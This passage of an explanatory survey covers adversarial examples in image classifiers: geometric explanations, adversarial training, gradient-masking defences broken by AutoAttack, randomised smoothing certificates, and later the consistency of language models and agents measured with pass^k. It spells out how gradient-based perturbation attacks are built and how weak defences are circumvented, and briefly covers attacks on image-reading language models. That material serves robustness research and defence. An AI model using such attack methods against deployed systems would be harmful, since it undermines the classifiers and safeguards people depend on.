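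The same reasoning applies to a classifier with few errors. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of the sphere and all its errors lie in one round cap, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from the rest of the sphere. A typical point is then about 0.042 from an error. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises this distance only to 0.056. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar bound for an artificial dataset of concentric spheres, linking the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves that adversarial examples must exist on a sphere whatever the shape of the boundary between categories.

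These theorems assume that the data are spread widely. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that the results for images hold only if no category is too concentrated, and cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable when the categories are concentrated enough. Photographs of cats are a tiny, highly structured fraction of all possible pixel patterns. People still classify them correctly after the same small changes, and some networks do so for many test images, so a large number of pixels does not by itself make adversarial examples unavoidable.

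Other geometric accounts use this concentration. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe ordinary images as a surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. Training teaches a network how to classify images on the surface, but many directions lead off it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, add that a boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data. If all the mangoes in the training set have stems of almost the same length, a classifier can give stem length a large weight with little effect on its training error. Trimming a stem slightly could then change the classifier's answer.

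*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar et al., 2026) attributes part of the problem to training that ends before the network has converged in these off-surface directions. In the paper's experiments, training for longer improved robustness even without adversarial examples in the training data. Off-surface directions cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have also found adversarial examples on the surface.

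### The images that a network confidently calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the network's own categories. For a category $c$, they consider every possible image, natural or not, that the network assigns to $c$ with more than 90% confidence:

$$S_c = \{\, x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}$$

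They call this the network's perceptual manifold for the category. To sample from it, they start with an image of random pixel values. They repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the logarithm of $p(c \mid x)$, resetting any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and stop when the network's confidence passes 90%.

They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ along the samples' principal directions, which are the independent directions in which they vary:

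$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.1, it is about 1.2.

The second estimate compares the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the probability that $r_2/r_1$ is at most $\mu$ is $1 - \mu^{-d}$. The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in 20. This method needs an enormous number of samples in high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

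The participation ratios were as follows:

| Model | Values per image | Natural images of a category | Network's confident set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Standard ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The neighbour method gave a dimension of about 20 for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the standard network's set. Samples from that set look like random noise to people. The network classified 94.8% of ordinary test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. For CLIP, each set contained images with a high similarity score to a written description. A string of random letters gave a set with about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

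To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a root-mean-square radius of $R$, placed at random among the possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\; \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2$$

Two random pixel values have an average squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid extends along $d$ directions, so only the other $D-d$ contribute to the first term. For $D = 3{,}072$, this term is about 509 when $d$ is 20 and 2 when $d$ is 3,060. The second term adds distance if the ellipsoid is too narrow to reach the image. In the example, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

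Even a squared distance of 50 is too far for an ordinary attack, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. An attack doesn't need to produce 90% confidence in the wrong category, but the model still implies only that the set gets closer as the dimension increases, which doesn't mean an attack can reach it.

They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have confident sets of lower dimension. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from a random image to the set rose from near zero to about 600. But even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, a few categories had lower ratios, between 80 and 140, and their samples included recognisable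 horses, dogs and deer. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same general relationship.

### What the dimension measures

The high figure for standard networks shows that their confident sets extend in nearly every direction, since all the samples belong to those sets. The comparison with people is less secure, because Salvatore and colleagues measured a collection of natural photographs, not every image that a person would call a cat. People also recognise a cat after any change of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, and these altered images extend in all 3,072 directions around the photograph. The human category therefore also has full dimension in the strict sense. A set with many dimensions can still have very little volume, so the difference must lie in how far the two sets extend, or in their volume, which the researchers did not measure.

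The sampling method also affects the result. Random starting images already vary in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a small adjustment, the samples are still mostly the original noise and have a high participation ratio. A large adjustment can remove much of that variation. The dimension and the distance from a random image therefore partly measure the same thing, so their agreement supports the theory less than agreement between two independent tests would.

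Another difficulty is that robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, so most of those images miss the 90% threshold and fall outside the networks' confident sets. Standard networks often assign at least 95%. Some of the drop in dimension might therefore reflect lower confidence rather than a better representation of what a cat looks like.

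Even a perfect measurement across 18 networks would not show that high dimension causes vulnerability, because nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional categories. Robust networks are usually trained on adversarial examples, which could both raise robust accuracy and shrink the confident sets. To test whether dimension is the cause, researchers would need to reduce it by some other method and check whether robust accuracy rises.

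### Can several explanations be right?

The explanations conflict most clearly over whether adversarial examples are avoidable. If the sphere theorems applied to photographs, every classifier would have adversarial examples, whereas Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to features that a different training method could exclude. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot be the only cause, because a robust network not only ignores particular features but also has a smaller set of images that it classifies confidently. But a network that ignores thousands of faint patterns has fewer ways to become confident that an image shows a cat, so discarding features could itself shrink that set.

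Many of the other claims are compatible. Non-robust features explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people miss, and the linear calculation explains how tiny changes to thousands of pixels can reverse those patterns. Together, they could produce a large confident set. The claim of exact linearity has held up least well. As Salvatore and colleagues note, attacks that recalculate the best direction after each of many small steps work better than a single step, but recalculating would not help if the network were exactly linear.

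Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another explanation. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the overlap does little harm. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once, and their small overlaps add up. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1 and the attacker raises each feature's activation by 0.2, the "cat" signal rises by 1. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that the pattern of overlaps predicts which attacks succeed, and considers whether shared patterns explain why attacks transfer between models.

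Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition affects vulnerability, and whether the reverse is also true, in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made fewer features active at a time, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable. When they trained the networks on adversarial examples, the packing decreased. Nobody had a way to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network, so there they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of packing. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this effect to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In its account, training on adversarial examples makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. The evidence includes an artificial dataset whose designers chose which features were robust, which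 nobody can do for photographs.

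## Can models be made robust to worst-case changes?

The most successful practical defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big]$$

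In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on an image, with the weights $\theta$ fixed. In the outer problem, training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the altered images.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst-case change shifts each input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, which lowers the score for the correct label by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A feature therefore helps on average only if it favours the correct label by more than $\varepsilon$, so adversarial training discourages the classifier from relying on thousands of faint patterns.

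No such formula exists for a deep network, so developers approximate the worst change. They start from a random allowed change and compute the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel value. They move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, cut back any change that exceeds 8/255, and usually repeat this ten times before updating the weights. Each training step then takes about nine times as much computation. The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues needs less computation, but Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) note in *MeanSparse* that networks trained on it do not resist more complex attacks.

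Amini and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in both ways and attacked each version with changes of different sizes:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (limit 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |

Adversarial training lowered this network's ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points. It also protected the network less against changes larger than the limit used in training, and accuracy was 12.0% for changes of size 16/255.

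### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers proposed many other defences, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. Often the defence had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero and cannot guide an attack. But changes of 8/255 can push many values to a different level. An attacker can find such changes by trial and error, or by following the gradient of the same network without the rounding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018.

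AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, made it harder to overestimate robustness by accident. It needs no tuning by the developer, and one of the attacks, Square Attack, does not use gradients. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of that name, reports that in a large study AutoAttack tested almost every defence more stringently than its original publication had.

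RobustBench now lists more than 120 models and uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The benchmark restricts which models can enter, for example by excluding those whose gradients are zero. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence, because developers could otherwise tailor their defences to AutoAttack.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 71.07% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024, and Amini and colleagues raised it to 75.28% later that year. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists Amini and colleagues' model as the most robust of the 98 in the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 track. Without an attack, the model correctly classifies 9,363 of the 10,000 test images (93.63%), but AutoAttack changes its answer on 1,835 of those.

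The last gain came without further training. Amini and colleagues added a filter before each activation function in the model of Bartoldson and colleagues. When an internal value lies close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about ordinary images, but an attacker can still exploit them. In an ordinarily trained network, the same filter gave almost no protection at 8/255.

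The filter blocks small variations, so it also hides the gradient, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They checked for this on the small ResNet-18. The filter raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.4% to 60.3%. An adaptive attack removed only a little of the benefit, leaving accuracy at 53.6%, compared with 51.6% without the filter. This suggests that most of the gain is real, but they did not report adaptive attack results for the record model.

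*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a model that makes random choices as it runs and had no adversarial training. The model was tested with a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs to find a useful gradient. This differs from the leaderboard's test, and randomness can make an attack fail without making the model robust, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

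### A guarantee from noisy copies

A failed attack does not prove that no attack would work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a method that gives a proof for each image. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only some of the classifications.

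Suppose the winning category gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other category gets at most $p_B$. The answer then stays the same for every change whose length is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit conversion that Miller and colleagues used for their accuracy lines. If $p_B$ is set to $1-p_A$, the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With noise of 0.5 and a 99% vote,

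$$R = 0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$$

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would lose votes fastest as the attacker moves the image. It turns out to be a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to the change. Its vote after a change of length $\|\delta\|$ is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the vote from 99% to 91%, a change of length 1 lowers it to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%. No other classifier with the same starting vote can have a lower vote after a change of the same length, so the proof applies to neural networks of any size or design.

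The true vote share has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8 times the noise level, or 1.9 in the example.

On ImageNet, 49% of test images had certified correct answers at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 57% to 44% across the models used for these radii, because more noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture.

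The certificate also covers less than it may seem to. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 does not cover everything the leaderboard allows. Covering all of it at the same noise level would take a vote of about 99.97%. A slight rotation can easily produce an even longer change. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it can apply to a wrong answer. An attacker may also be able to bring the vote close to a tie, and then the practical version of the method gives no answer.

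### The cost in accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that making a model robust can unavoidably reduce its ordinary accuracy. Suppose one strong feature indicates the correct label for 95% of images, and an attacker cannot alter it. Thousands of weak features are each only slightly informative, but together they are almost always right. An allowed change can reverse all the weak features, so that they look exactly as they would for the other label.

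A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is wrong on 1% of images, so it must be right on at least four-fifths of the 5% where the strong feature is misleading. It can do this only by relying on the weak features. Suppose an attacker takes an image whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The result looks just like an image with the opposite label and a misleading strong feature, so the classifier gives the wrong answer at least four-fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

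This argument requires that the last few percentage points of accuracy depend on features the attacker can reverse. If robust features were enough to classify every image, one model could be both accurate and robust. People are both accurate and robust on most photographs, so the argument does not show that robust models must lose as much accuracy as they now do.

The present cost is nonetheless large. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design:

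| Test | Models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy compared with a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons across Bunzel's tests use a related design because no figure was available for the exact one. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.5% on unaltered images, and the record robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. The smallest gap to the ordinary model's score was 4.3 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

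Undefended models show signs of the same conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) fitted a curve to 18 ImageNet models. On this curve, the change needed to fool a model roughly halves as its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The paper suggests that telling apart similar categories, such as breeds of dog, makes a model more sensitive to small differences, and an attacker can use that sensitivity.

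### The extra data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a simple data model, robust accuracy can also require many more training examples than ordinary accuracy. The result holds for every training algorithm and every family of models, because a sample only large enough for ordinary accuracy does not contain the information needed for robust accuracy.

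A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose each image has 3,072 values that average +1 for one category and −1 for the other, with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 4. A developer reverses the signs of the training examples from the second category, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With a single training example, most of each weight is noise. The noise largely cancels out on a new image, so ordinary accuracy is above 99.9%. But an attacker who can move each value by 0.5 can exploit every noisy weight at once, which lowers accuracy to about 2%. Averaging four examples raises accuracy under this attack to roughly 75%, and averaging ten raises it above 99%.

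Photographs do not follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues still found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets. Amini and colleagues' results fit this pattern too. One leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 99.2% on its training images to 93.3% on test images, a difference of about 6 points. Under attack, it fell from 93.4% to 73.9%, a difference of almost 20 points.

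CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers now generate more. Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make hundreds of millions. More training examples can narrow the gap between robust and ordinary models, but *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) identifies cases where they widen it.

### Limits on what can be proved

The sphere theorems of Gilmer, Shafahi and their colleagues rely on an effect called concentration of measure and apply only to widely spread data. They therefore do not show whether robust accuracy on photographs must stay below 100%.

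In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) constructed distributions in which the two categories are always some distance apart, and proved that a network can classify every training and test example correctly yet be unstable on nearly half of them. With 10,000 examples, their formula gives a probability above 99.9% that at least 4,800 are unstable. Almost any small random change flips the network's answer on these examples, so an attacker hardly needs to search for one that works.

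Suppose for simplicity that every good mango has a softness of exactly 0.7 and every bad one 0.5. The rule "good if softness is at least 0.7" makes no mistakes, but it misclassifies a good mango that is even slightly harder. The rule "good if softness is at least 0.6" also makes no mistakes, and it tolerates any change in softness of less than 0.1. Both rules have an error rate of zero, so empirical risk minimisation with that loss does not favour the second.

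Bastounis and colleagues proved that a stable network with the same architecture exists too, and that its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one. The mango rules illustrate how this is possible. Multiplying all the weights and thresholds of both rules by 0.001 leaves their answers unchanged but makes the numerical difference between the rules a thousand times smaller. Penalising large weights therefore doesn't remove the instability.

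The theorem shows that the unstable network can exist, but not that ordinary training finds it or that photographs follow such a distribution. It also assumes a final step that converts the network's output to yes or no, and a loss that depends only on this answer. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could expose the instability, although checking every small change to an input with many dimensions may take too much computation.

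The last result is that a network can be stable on every example a developer has checked and still be unstable on a future one. In one case with 20 input values, about one input in two million is unstable, and a check of 10,000 examples would miss the problem 99.5% of the time. Such a check can show that unstable inputs are rare, since Hoeffding's inequality applies to stability as well as accuracy, but it cannot rule them out, and an attacker may be able to find them. Randomised smoothing partly avoids this difficulty by certifying each new input as it arrives.

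### Does scale help?

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with computation by adversarially training networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss under attack with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of images and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Better generated images lower $B$ and $E$. The fit showed that the previous record model was too large for the amount of data it had seen. For the same training computation, a network with less than a third as many weights and more images reached 71.6%, about a point higher.

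The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their largest runs took more than $10^{21}$ operations. The forecast extrapolates a very long way from one type of network and one way of training it. The filter that Amini and colleagues added gained another 1.6 points with only a single pass through the training images, so better methods can beat the forecast.

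Invalid test images may explain part of the predicted ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered images that the model with 73.71% robust accuracy got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the altered picture no longer clearly showed its original category. Some had become convincing pictures of something else. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

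Salvatore and colleagues write that the changes that fool networks do not fool people, which describes attacks on ordinary networks well. Attacks on robust networks seem different, because they have to alter what the picture shows. But three participants from the same team are too few to establish how often this happens. The attacks also targeted the network, so the 90% figure does not measure how people would do against changes designed to fool people.

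Larger collections of ordinary images have a weaker effect. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the share of correct answers that adversarial changes overturned. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2 percentage point drop in that share, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights with a 13.4 point drop. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so these figures do not separate the two effects.

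The study tested visible changes, such as coloured masks, noise and artistic styles, that were not tailored to a particular model, so its results provide little evidence about worst-case changes. They do show how narrow the benefit of training on altered images can be. When Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images with geometric masks, the networks handled masks of new shapes but not masks in new colours.

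Developers can also spend more computation when a model answers, for instance by letting it reason for longer. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that answer questions about images and found that it helps mainly when the model is already fairly robust. In one test, they added an instruction to ignore misleading text in the image and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the answer the attacker wants is less probable. The instruction raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for a model with extensive adversarial training. It made almost no difference for a model with less of this training, and the attack still succeeded against a model with none.

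McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model has to interpret an altered image reasonably well before it can apply an instruction to that image. Consistent with this, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until they adversarially trained its image-processing part. Deliberate attacks still succeed against language models too.

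## How often do models fail at tasks they can do?

A language model can also fail when nobody is attacking it, for instance by answering a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A benchmark score usually counts one try per question, so it doesn't measure this inconsistency. It also averages over different kinds of question, so a model can score well and still fail at one kind, just as the mango line was 90% accurate but wrong about every mushy mango. If the test questions were in the training data, the score may reflect memory more than skill.

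### Counting repeated tries

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ tries is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all of them are:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \mathrm{pass}{\wedge}k = p^k$$

If a model has a probability $p$ of 0.98 of succeeding on each of 16 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) is practically 100%, but the chance that all of them succeed (pass^k) is only 72%. Pass@k suits a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can check each attempt, while a shop that lets a model handle refunds and wants every one to be right should use pass^k.

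The 72% depends on the tries being independent. Two models could both score 98% on a test of 100 questions. If one has a 98% chance of success on every question, its average pass^k over 16 tries is 72%. If the other always gets the same 98 questions right and the same two wrong, its average is 98%.

Nobody knows $p$ in practice. Evaluators therefore record $n$ tries at a question, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate what share of the possible groups of $k$ tries would pass:

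$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{pass}{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With five correct answers in six tries, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that a model completes a task in all of k attempts. They tested models on simulated customer service, which involved talking to a customer and changing records in a database. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Newer models still have this problem on harder tasks. Lorenzo, Nicoletti and Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, ran seven leading models five times each on 100 programming tasks, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. They chose difficult tasks, and the figure does not separate tasks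 that a model never completes from those it completes only sometimes.

### Sixteen tries at simple questions

To measure inconsistency on its own, researchers need tasks that are clearly within a model's ability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names, layout or the order of clauses but required the same skill, and kept only those that some model also failed.

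Four people answered each original question without tools. Kelly and colleagues kept a family of questions only if at least three of the four answered its original question correctly. An audit removed another 115 families for problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. This left 136 families of four prompts each, 544 in total, of which 58% include an image.

Eighteen models then answered every prompt six times. The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that four tries at each of the four prompts, sixteen in all, are correct. Eight of the models scored as follows:

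| Model | One try | All four tries at a prompt | All sixteen tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

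The top five models average 85.8% when all sixteen answers must be right. But each model got at least one of the sixteen right in every family, which Kelly and colleagues take as evidence that the models rarely lack the ability to solve the problems.

That conclusion is too generous for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right in about 70% of families. The actual figure is 92.4%, because it fails the same prompts nearly every time. It got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of prompts and all four right on 97.5%, so its results were mixed on only about 0.4% of prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got at least one try right on 83.6% and all four right on 52.6%, so its results were mixed on about 31%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

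A model may fail a prompt every time and still have the general skill that the prompt tests. A model that couldn't count objects would fail all four counting prompts in a family, but models that failed one prompt in a family were barely more likely to fail the others. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 93.8% of prompts. If failures within a family were unrelated, it would get every try right on all four prompts in $0.938^4$, or 77.4%, of families. It did so in 80.5%. Among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt.

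Different models often had trouble with the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. It accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three together. Some detail of a particular picture or wording evidently causes trouble for models from several companies.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. A language model classified the errors by cause, and a second model's classification gave 72%. Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Gemini 4 Neon did not improve overall with longer reasoning.

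At least one model had already failed each prompt before it was included, so these failure rates don't apply to everyday requests. This selection affects comparisons between models less, since 16 of the 18 came out after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting prompts. The score is also very sensitive to mistakes in the test. One wrong answer key would lower an otherwise perfect model's score by 0.7 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra's entire shortfall from a perfect score amounts to about ten families.

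The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. On the final set of original questions, 90.8% of individual human answers were correct, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and people weren't asked to answer each question sixteen times. People and models do fail at different tasks. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

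### The same problem in other words

Researchers tested small changes of wording well before Humanity's First Exam. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, and changed the names and numbers to make 50 new versions of each. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the paper presented this as a sign that they could not reason properly.

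Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their analysis did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. The original evidence was therefore too weak for a general conclusion about reasoning, although some of the small models depended on details that shouldn't matter.

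*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports newer tests of the same 100 problems, which suggest that stronger models cope with most changes in wording and format. Adding irrelevant sentences severely affected only GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker models. The sharpest failures came from problems with an impossible premise, which have no correct answer. Kelly and colleagues found a similar weakness in current models, which in 8% of their wrong answers accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail.

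### Agents that work one day and fail the next

Inconsistency can cost more when a model acts through tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to define twelve metrics for such agents, in four groups:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or count |
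|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, kinds of action, order of actions and resources used across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or users reword a request |
| Predictability | Three comparisons of stated confidence with actual success |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Researchers ran 15 models, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task from two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, from which they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

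The metric for consistent results uses the share $\hat p$ of runs in which the agent completes a task:

$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Two agents that are both 60% accurate can therefore have very different averages. If one always completes the same 60% of tasks, its average is 1, and its owner can give the remaining tasks to someone else. If the other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, its average is 0.04, and its owner can't tell in advance which runs will fail. However, an agent that fails every run also scores 1, so this metric is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

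Rabanser and colleagues measured sensitivity to rewording by dividing accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The rewordings imitated ordinary typing, with abbreviations, small errors and unfinished sentences. Agents' scores varied considerably, but most agents handled failed tool calls well.

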